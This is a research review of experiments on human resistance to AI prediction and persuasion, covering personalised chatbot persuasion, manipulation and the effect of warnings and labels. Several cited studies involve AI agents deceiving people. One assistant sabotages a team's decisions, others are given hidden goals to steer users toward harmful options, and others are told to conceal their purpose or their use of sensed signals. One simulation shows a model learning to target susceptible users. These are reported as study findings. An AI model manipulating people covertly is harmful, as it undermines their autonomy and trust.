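Wong and colleagues weakened the comparison between the two groups by removing students with extreme scores, ten of whom did not know about the predictor and only two of whom did. If the ten were unusually poor at being random, removing them would hide a benefit of knowing about the predictor. Compression is also only one test of randomness, and a sequence that passes it might still contain patterns that a better predictor could find.

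The students improved while playing an opponent that exploited their patterns, and chatbot users don't get that kind of feedback. *Assessing randomness and complexity in human motion trajectories* describes a pursuit game with even more explicit feedback. A program learned each player's movement habits, and in some trials a beep sounded whenever it had correctly predicted the next move. The beeps did not make people's movements more irregular than a score at the end of each trial did, so the feedback apparently doesn't have to be immediate.

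### A predictor that fits each player

Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, tested something closer to an individual model. Their participants played an attacker who chose among four kinds of attack in each of 50 games and earned five cents for every success. The computer defended by predicting which attack would come next. Its model gives each attack a value U, which changes after every result:

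change in U = α(R − U)

R is the result and α is the learning rate, or how strongly one result affects the player. For example, suppose an attack has a value of 0.5 and α is 0.2. A failure (R = 0) lowers the value to 0.4, and a success (R = 1) raises it to 0.6. The model predicts that the player will favour attacks with high values. One version of the defender kept α fixed, while another kept re-estimating it to fit the individual player.

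A defender choosing at random would find its best defence in 25% of games. The version with a fixed learning rate found it in about 32%, and the individually fitted version in about 30%. Fitting the learning rate to the player did not help, and neither version did much better than chance.

Veksler and colleagues suspected that players were adapting to the predictor. In a further experiment, the individually fitted defender did not use its predictions for the first 30 games, then used them in the last 20. The table shows how many of the 40 players in each group were predictable in those 20 games. The bottom row shows the binomial expectation if each prediction has a 25% chance of being right.

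| Defender in the first 30 games | Predicted 40% of the time or more | Predicted 15–35% | Predicted 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor from the start | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Random mixture of defences | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| Fixed strategy | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 4 | 32 | 4 |

Players who had faced the predictor from the start were much harder to predict. Veksler and colleagues suggest that the five players it almost never predicted had worked out its guesses and done the opposite. One of them avoided the predicted attack 20 times in a row. The probability that a given player would do this by luck is about 3 in 1,000, but with 40 players, the chance that at least one would is about 12%. Luck alone would also put about four players in the group that was almost never predicted. The figures are good evidence that people can become less predictable, but they do little to show that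 anyone outguessed the machine.

Veksler and colleagues conclude that a defender should hide its ability to predict until a critical moment, much as Scriven advised a predictor with secret data to do. This conclusion may overstate what hiding achieves, because someone who plays 30 games against a fixed strategy has time to find an attack that works and make it a habit, which would make her predictable even if she knew about the predictor. Players were told only that a computer controlled the other side, so they had to adapt to their losses without warning.

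### Catching a movement before it starts

In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues staged a contest between people and a program that read their brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the readiness potential, an electrical signal that slowly builds up in the brain before a spontaneous movement. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light, then could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this phase to train the program to detect an approaching movement, then had it control the red light. The program predicted, imperfectly, whether and when a person would move, but not which movement she would make.

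People could often cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the research group's own account, puts the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement starts. If the red light came on later than that, people could not stop themselves. The group cautions that this point probably varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds, by Matsuhashi and Hallett.

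So a correct prediction that someone is about to move doesn't mean that she must. But participants stopped because they saw a red light, as the game required, not because they detected the prediction and decided to defy it. The machine changed their behaviour by acting on its prediction, and by stopping they also gave up the chance to score on that turn.

The experiment is also a poor guide to more considered choices. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports recent evidence that the readiness potential found before arbitrary movements may be absent before deliberate decisions. Someone deciding whether to answer a chatbot usually has several seconds, so a limit of a fifth of a second is unlikely to stop her from resisting.

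### Newer models of human choice

Before the adversary experiments, learned models already predicted choices better than hand-built ones. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, studied 101 people who pressed one of two buttons to win snacks. They trained networks on all but one person in a group, then predicted the choices of the person left out. The networks predicted better than the standard models, partly because healthy and depressed participants tended to switch buttons after winning, whereas the simplest standard models assume that a reward makes people more likely to repeat a choice.

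Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, found a similar advantage in larger datasets. One contained 8,257 sequences of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Their network's average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard statistical model of sequences. Like the 2019 networks, it learned how people in general behave and used this to predict someone new.

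A learned model can also make an adversary more harmful. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with a human team for ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for 15 rounds. It used a model learned from data with 13 teams and a hand-built model of human thinking with 12. Teams facing the learned model scored clearly below the level projected from their first ten rounds. The learned model also did significantly more damage than the hand-built one, whose effect could have been chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result supports the approach that Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan took.

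The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) influences a person in order to learn about her, whereas systems usually learn about a person first. It estimates her strategy as she plays and steers the game towards situations in which her next choice will reveal the most about her goal. Withholding information beforehand offers less protection against such an opponent, because the robot draws out the information during the game.

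It is hard to tell from this work whether machines have become better at predicting a particular person, because the tasks and measures differ. An error of 0.12 in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, can't be compared with a 70% preference for a coloured square. The digital twins built from language models are tested differently again, on predicting survey answers and message ratings rather than the moves of someone trying to win.

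### Small stakes and missing defences

Participants in these contests had little to gain by resisting. In the two-choice task of 2020, they received 40 cents for taking part and could win at most 50 more. In the competition, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that, against their algorithm, players who divided their choices almost evenly between the squares collected 28 rewards and the others collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents. The sessions were also short, and the tasks involved no conversation or relationship. People with more at stake might try harder, but a system with a year of someone's messages would also have far more data than a few minutes of button presses provide.

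Most of the people a program tried to steer had no reason to defend themselves, so the experiments don't show how well they could have done so. In the two-choice task, tossing a coin would have been a good defence. Someone who did this would choose the target half the time and collect 25 rewards on average, however the adversary placed them. Players in the competition averaged about 25 rewards against the winning algorithm, so they would have earned about as much by tossing a coin.

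The same coin would fail badly in the self-restraint task, producing about 175 errors in 350 trials. The only defence in that task is to stay alert until the end. In the trust game, an investor can protect herself completely by sharing nothing and keeping her 20 units a round. But if she shared everything with an honest trustee who returned half of the tripled sum, she would have 30, so sharing nothing costs her 10 units in every round she could have played with such a partner.

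## Trials of whether AI persuades better when it knows the person

Most of the steering in the two-choice task did not depend on how the individual player behaved. Persuasion through words might be similar, with most of the effect coming from arguments that would move almost anyone. Trials therefore have to separate how persuasive a system is to people in general from how much more persuasive it becomes when it knows the person.

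To test whether a chatbot persuades better when it knows the person, researchers run the same model on the same task with and without data about the participant, and decide at random which version each participant gets. They need this comparison because a chatbot can change opinions without any personal data. Suppose people who discuss a policy with the version that has no data end up 10 points more favourable to the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who chat about something else. If the difference is 11 points for the version with data, the data add 1 point. A user who kept all her data from this chatbot would avoid that 1 point, on average, but her opinion would still move by 10.

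Some trials also test messages that the model tailors to false data about the participant. These are easier to beat than a plain message, because a message that fits badly can put people off. For example, if a plain message moves people by 10 points, one tailored to true data by 10 and one tailored to false data by 6, the true data give a 4-point lead over the false data but no gain over the plain message.

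### The disagreement in 2024

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested the kind of advertising that Cambridge Analytica had claimed to offer. They used a language model to score how well ten real political ads from Facebook would each appeal to people who are open to new experiences. British participants rated the persuasiveness of each ad from 1 to 5 and answered a personality questionnaire. Participants gave higher ratings to ads that were closer to their own level of openness. For each standard deviation of distance between person and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 points in a sample of 440 people and by 0.08 points in a sample of 804.

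Simchon and colleagues then had two language models rewrite ads for people high or low in openness, and tested each set on about 800 people. The effect shrank to 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for those by the older GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. They argue that small effects matter when ads reach many people. In their simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match put about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the rating scale. They count these people as persuaded, but someone can find an ad persuasive without changing her vote. None of the four studies compared a matched ad with an untailored one, so part of the advantage may come from mismatched ads doing worse.

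Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported broader success in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also published in 2024. ChatGPT wrote messages tailored to people's personality, politics or moral values, and the messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) did compare tailored messages with an untailored one. GPT-4 wrote short texts arguing for a position on one of four political issues. Some participants received a text tailored to between one and nine of their own demographic and political attributes, some a text tailored to the wrong attributes, and others the best text GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The table shows how far each kind of text moved opinions, in percentage points, compared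 with a control group.

| Issue | Plain message | Tailored to the person | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were not significantly more or less persuasive than either of the other two kinds. On China sanctions and NATO, they were significantly less persuasive than plain messages. Each additional personal attribute added only 0.13 points, which could be chance.

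These results are compatible with those of Simchon and colleagues. Correct tailoring beat wrong tailoring by 1.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the clearest result was that plain messages beat wrongly tailored ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for donation appeals written by language models. Wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both its studies, while correctly tailored appeals raised more than plain ones in only one.

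Someone who feeds a system false details about herself may be better protected than someone who tells it nothing. In the trial by Hackenburg and Margetts, a person the system had no data on would have received the plain message, whereas tailoring messages to the wrong attributes halved the average effect. This defence would stop working once the operator noticed that tailored messages were failing with her and went back to plain ones.

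Teeny and Matz cautioned in a letter that the result was not conclusive evidence that AI can't make personalised persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed. They had tested only one model, instructed in one way, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

### Debates and longer conversations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested persuasion in debates rather than single messages. Each of their 900 participants debated GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and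 after the debate.

Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without the data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher than with that same human baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it. Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (p = 0.04).

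That conclusion requires a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, and the original calculation contained an error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that the personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = 0.07). The best estimate still favours tailoring by a wide margin, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect.

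A much larger trial gives a smaller and more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults take part in experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 points out of 100. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

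- They added the participant's initial opinion, and her own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine further items, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They used a second model, called a reward model, to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and pick the one it predicted would persuade her most. In a random half of these conversations, the reward model also had her personal data.

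Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The gain is probably real but only about a twentieth of the total effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models that adapted to the listener by first drawing out her views, or by appealing to her moral values, were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

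Even the version without personal data could draw on what the participant revealed in conversation, and anyone who argues about politics for nine minutes reveals a good deal about herself. The reward model used the conversation so far to choose replies, whether or not it also had a file on the participant. This selection added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models. Some of that gain may have come from replies that suited the particular person, but the selected replies also contained more factual claims, which would have helped persuade anyone. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file adds to whatever a person reveals while talking. Deleting the file would not stop her from revealing the same information in another conversation.

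### How persuasive AI is without a file

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with human persuaders, so its results are about general persuasiveness. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

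The researchers also limited the AI's replies to roughly 50 words, about the length of a debater's, and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering. These limits cut its effect by 4.2 points, leaving it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Limiting the length and speed of replies removed about ten times as much persuasion as personal data had added in the 2025 trials. The comparison is rough because the models and participants differed, but it suggests that a user might protect herself better by getting a chatbot to answer briefly and slowly than by hiding her age and political party. She probably can't rely on spotting false claims, because participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

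Most of the effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about a single political conversation, but less reassuring about an AI companion that can resume the conversation every night.

Research reviews contain little evidence on tailoring by AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised the model's messages. It found almost no difference on average between the persuasiveness of language models and humans, although results varied widely between studies. An older review of 702 experimental tests, which Simchon and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.17 between matching a message to its audience and persuasion, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

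### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it can use signals that, unlike age and personality, change during the conversation. The 24 participants, recruited through a university, wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen to defend, on subjects such as education and the cost of living.

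With sensing on, the chatbot received data after each turn on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with their resting values. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. With sensing off, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could see no difference. They had one conversation of each kind, in varying order. The experimenter then told them the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had another conversation of each kind.

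Before this announcement, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with sensing off. The 1.42-point difference has a confidence interval of 0.66 to 2.17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 24 people.

Opinions moved less than ratings did. Across conversations before and after the announcement, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing on (53%) and in 12 of 46 with sensing off (26%). They moved away from it in six conversations of each kind. These counts omit three conversations in which the participant started neutral.

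The result does not show that the chatbot understood what anyone was feeling, because its instructions and style also changed when sensing was switched on. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive to everyone, regardless of their pupil responses.

In a preliminary check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone. The signals therefore affected what the chatbot wrote, though they may not have helped it suit the person. Giving the chatbot somebody else's signals, with the same instructions, would have tested this.

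After the announcement, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. This doesn't establish that awareness protected people, because everyone heard the announcement between the second and third conversations. Its effect can't be separated from the other differences between the two halves of the session. By the third conversation, participants had already met both styles of argument and moved on to different topics, and the novelty may have worn off.

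The average rating dropped abruptly, from 3.24 in the second conversation to 1.96 in the third, which makes gradual boredom a less likely explanation. But everyone who reached the third conversation had heard the announcement, so there is no way to know what the ratings would have been without it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a trial that compares informed with uninformed participants.

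Even if the announcement lowered the ratings, it had no detectable effect on how far opinions moved. One participant, who by then knew about the sensing, said they "couldn't really tell what [the chatbot] was doing with it".

### Hidden goals and susceptible people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, varied the chatbot's goal instead of its data. They asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions, either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three agents based on GPT-4o. The first agent's goal was to help them. The second's hidden goal was to steer them to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list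 of established psychological tactics.

In financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second agent and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the helpful one (36% in the paper's abstract). In emotional decisions, the rates were 42%, 42% and 13%. The third agent's list of tactics therefore made almost no difference, presumably because GPT-4o could already manipulate people without it. The list may also have made the agent easier to detect. In financial decisions, 29% of participants with the third agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% with the second.

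All three agents, including the helpful one, had the participants' personality scores, so the trial can't show how much this knowledge contributed. The two manipulative agents also had instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with each person's traits. The trial does show that an agent's hidden goal can do a lot of harm, and people can't change that goal by hiding their data.

People with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. An operator could use such a link to choose whom to target, even if it sent them all the same message. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues (2024), training on user feedback taught a model to single out susceptible users. Trials with real people are needed to find out how much harm this behaviour does.

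The trials that compare AI with and without personal data don't test whether the data help a system choose whom to persuade or when. In these trials, the AI tries to persuade every participant at a time the researchers chose, and the researchers measure whether the data make its message more persuasive. A system that knew when a user was tired could wait until then and send the same message it would send anyone.

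### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the trials comes from the kind of personal data they used. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that demographic data might help so little because the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone, or because GPT-4 may represent a group's beliefs inaccurately or apply the group's typical view to every member. Demographics also seldom reveal a vulnerability. A user's age and support for Labour don't show that she stays up late talking when the conversation turns to her sister. Personality scores and body signals come closer to revealing vulnerabilities, but the trials did not give a model a year of one person's conversations and a record of what had worked on her.

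The length of the exchange may matter too. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of their debates, so it had to choose its points more carefully than a model that makes 37 claims in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may work partly by raising the chance that a person meets the arguments she is most receptive to. If so, a long conversation can get some of the benefit of tailoring just by including more arguments. This would help explain why personal data seemed to matter more in the debates than in the 2025 trials, but the debate result is imprecise, and that could explain the difference just as well.

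*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found that people rated individual messages informed by their personality no higher than other messages. But people who received a larger share of personality-informed messages found the messages more personalised and appropriate overall, and reported fewer negative feelings. A trial of a single message would miss this cumulative effect.

The outcome measure also affects the result. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, ratings can still differ considerably from attitudes or intentions, as they did in the body-sensing study. Behaviour may not change even when these other measures do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested climate messages on American parents. The letters could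 increase empathy, but there was no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour, and a letter from the parent's own future child had little more effect than one from an unrelated person in the future.

An average can hide large differences between people. The 0.43 points in the 2025 trials could mean that personal data made everyone slightly easier to persuade, or that it added 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a system could exploit her own weakness. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people aged 46 or older were more susceptible to tailored messages than younger people were, but found no such difference by gender, education or party.

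Ethical limits make the people most susceptible to manipulation the hardest to study. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions. These precautions were right, but because of them the trials provide the least evidence about the people who would be the most useful targets for a manipulative system.

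## Trials of warnings: do people resist once they are told?

The body-sensing study had no uninformed group to compare with the participants who heard the announcement. Researchers who test warnings create such a group by choosing at random who is warned. By the early 1960s, psychologists were testing forewarning, which means telling people before they receive a message that someone intends it to influence them.

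### Forewarning before chatbots

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled the results of these experiments, which warned people about a message that would argue against their own view. Some experiments measured opinions after the message, and others measured them while people were still waiting for it. To compare studies with different scales, Wood and Quinn used a standardised difference:

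d = (average opinion of warned people − average opinion of unwarned people) / standard deviation

d is positive if warned people moved towards the message and negative if they resisted it. In the 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, d averaged −0.38. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, warned people would end up 9.5 points further from the message than unwarned people.

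Before the message, the warning had the opposite effect. In 20 studies, people moved towards an argument they had not yet heard (average d = +0.37). Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument feel gullible, and that agreeing in advance spares them the embarrassment. The shift was large when the warning named an expert as the source (0.71) and absent when it named a peer (−0.04). It nearly disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message (0.08), which suggests that people had not really changed their minds.

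How much people resisted the message itself depended on whether they cared about the topic and could think about it:

| Situation | Studies | Average d after the message |
|---|---|---|
| All studies in the main analysis | 17 | −0.38 |
| The topic affects the person soon | 6 | −0.92 |
| The topic matters little, or only much later | 6 | −0.01 |
| People list their thoughts between warning and message | 3 | −0.64 |
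| A task distracts people between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (could be chance) |

In several of the experiments on involvement, students heard about a new university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, that would start either almost immediately or years later. A warning produced strong resistance only if the policy would affect them.

Resistance therefore seems to take effort. People who care about a topic can use the warning to prepare counterarguments, but a warning does little for people who don't care or can't concentrate.

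The content of the warning made little difference. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade produced a d of −0.45, and those that mentioned only the topic and position produced −0.42. This is evidence against the idea that people resisted because of reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened, since stating the intent to persuade should threaten that freedom more. But few of the studies measured motives directly, so Wood and Quinn had to infer them from the pattern of opinions.

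Warned people were still somewhat persuaded. In the seven studies that included a group given neither a warning nor a message, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.37, but widens to −0.15 to 0.61 if the calculation allows for real differences between the studies. The evidence that warnings reduce persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much persuasion remains.

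### A pop-up on tailored ads

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about the tailoring itself. They recruited British participants who scored either high or low on openness to experience and showed each one the text of 15 real political ads from Facebook. Ten ads matched the participant's level of openness and five did not. Five of the matching ads, chosen at random, appeared with the warning in a pop-up that the participant had to close.

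The final version of the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason. In the second and third studies, the instructions said the pop-up came from a browser extension that compared each ad's text with the participant's answers to a personality questionnaire. Participants rated how persuasive they found each ad on a scale from 1 to 5.

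| Study | Participants | Ads that did not match | Matching ads with pop-up | Matching ads without pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The matching ads kept most of their advantage. The pop-up's estimated effect was 0.03 points in each of the first two studies, which could be chance, and 0.06 in the third, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. The effect was small enough to pass in all three studies, and they concluded that the pop-up had no practical effect.

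This conclusion depends on the threshold for a negligible effect, which was set at 0.126 points. The advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a pop-up could remove more than half of it and still count as having no practical effect. Averaged over the three studies, the pop-up removed about 0.04 points of an advantage of about 0.18, or roughly a quarter, though this estimate is quite uncertain. The trials show that the pop-up didn't eliminate the advantage, but they are weaker evidence that it had no effect.

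### A warning before a conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The preprint describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked with a chatbot instructed to change their opinion, and then answered again. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 issues, such as gun sales, the minimum wage or the death penalty.

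Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue.

In the first experiment, the general warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.5. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant (p = 0.86), but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or two. Across both experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Trust in generative AI fell by less than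 a point, which could be chance.

The percentage is less certain than its interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points, and found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points. Unwarned participants had shifted by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. However, the two averages probably weight the two experiments differently, and the 8.42 is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings helped in every calculation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

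The true reduction in persuasion could also be larger than 48%. The chatbot argued against the participant's first answer unless that answer was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. If opinions shift by 8 points and 2 of those come from this drift, a warning that removes 4 points halves the total shift but removes two thirds of the 6 points due to persuasion.

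### Why one warning did more than the other

Orchinik and Rand's 48% is a share of the chatbot's whole effect on attitudes, but Carrella and colleagues measured how much of a matching ad's extra appeal remained despite the pop-up. Every group in their trials saw ads, so the trials can't show what share of the ads' whole effect the pop-up removed.

The ad trials also measured ratings, which can move differently from opinions, as they did in the body-sensing study. Someone who has just read that an ad's style is meant to appeal to her may even rate the ad higher because she agrees that it does. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants took the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them. They defend ratings as a measure by citing a study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive later made them less susceptible to vaping.

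A warning also helps more when the message makes claims that people can dispute. When a chatbot defends the death penalty, a suspicious listener can question its claims, and in the older experiments resistance seems to have come from preparing such objections. An ad whose style suits an adventurous reader contains little for her to refute, so she can still enjoy the style after learning that it was chosen for her.

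The pop-up was also mainly about how the ad was written, whereas Orchinik and Rand's paragraph was about why a chatbot might present only one side. Participants in the ad trials also knew that the researchers were using their answers from earlier surveys, which they had given openly. Carrella and colleagues note that people object less to this than to the use of data gathered by tracking them across websites, so the pop-up may not have alarmed anyone.

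The studies also differ in their comparison groups, and this may be the most important difference. In the second and third ad studies, the instructions explained microtargeting to everybody before the first ad appeared, and participants knew that only some of the tailored ads would carry a pop-up. Everyone had therefore received a general warning, and the studies measured only what a pop-up on a particular ad added to it. Orchinik and Rand also found that adding particulars to a general warning had no detectable further effect, but their control group had received no warning at all. A pilot study by Carrella and colleagues compared separate groups with and without pop-ups, but it had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for.

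Participants may also guess what the researchers want and try to give it to them. Someone who has read that chatbots can manipulate people, and then answers the same question again, can easily guess that the researchers hope her answer hasn't changed. This could exaggerate the effect that Orchinik and Rand found. Their first experiment included a choice between two charities for a $100 donation, where pleasing the researchers would have meant sending the money to a charity the participant liked less, but this was only one of five items in the combined score. A wish to please the researchers can't explain the weak effect of the pop-up, because it would have led participants to give the flagged ads lower ratings.

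To settle the matter, a trial would have to give people tailored or untailored messages, with or without a warning, and measure their opinions before and after. Neither of these two trials did this. Orchinik and Rand used each participant's first answer to choose which side the chatbot would argue, but did not compare versions of the chatbot with and without personal data.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

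Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested more directly how much motives matter. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The researchers picked issues on which an earlier trial had found chatbots strongly persuasive, and reused that trial's most effective instructions, which tell the model to rely on facts and evidence and to conceal its goal.

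One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added word for word, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a notice, by 13.1 in the group with only the AI label, and by 6.3 in the group that had read the instructions. The two cards were otherwise identical, so the difference between their groups must come from the added information. The trial can't separate the effects of each part of that information, so the order to hide the purpose might have alarmed people more than the purpose itself.

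Participants who read the instructions reported arguing against the chatbot more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier. This fits the older finding that warned people resist by thinking of objections. The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers asked about arguing after measuring opinions, and people who had kept their opinions might remember arguing more than they did.

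This is the third experiment in which people who knew about an intent to persuade changed their views less. The three experiments used different chatbots and drew participants from two countries. The result also strengthens the case that motives matter, although a warning about style might still work if it gave people a reason to distrust the sender.

### Labels that identify AI

Telling people that a text was written by AI, or that their chat partner is an AI, is a much weaker intervention. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74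 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), although about 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Earlier studies disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which arguments labeled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than the same arguments labeled as human-written. It also describes experiments in which readers gave similar ratings to messages matched to their personality whether or not they knew an AI had written them. Tailoring might therefore weaken any protection a label gives, but these experiments also measured ratings, which have the same limits here as the ratings of ads.

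People talking to an AI often know that it is one without a label. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, recognised that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. The result rules out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, at least on people who can already recognise a chatbot.

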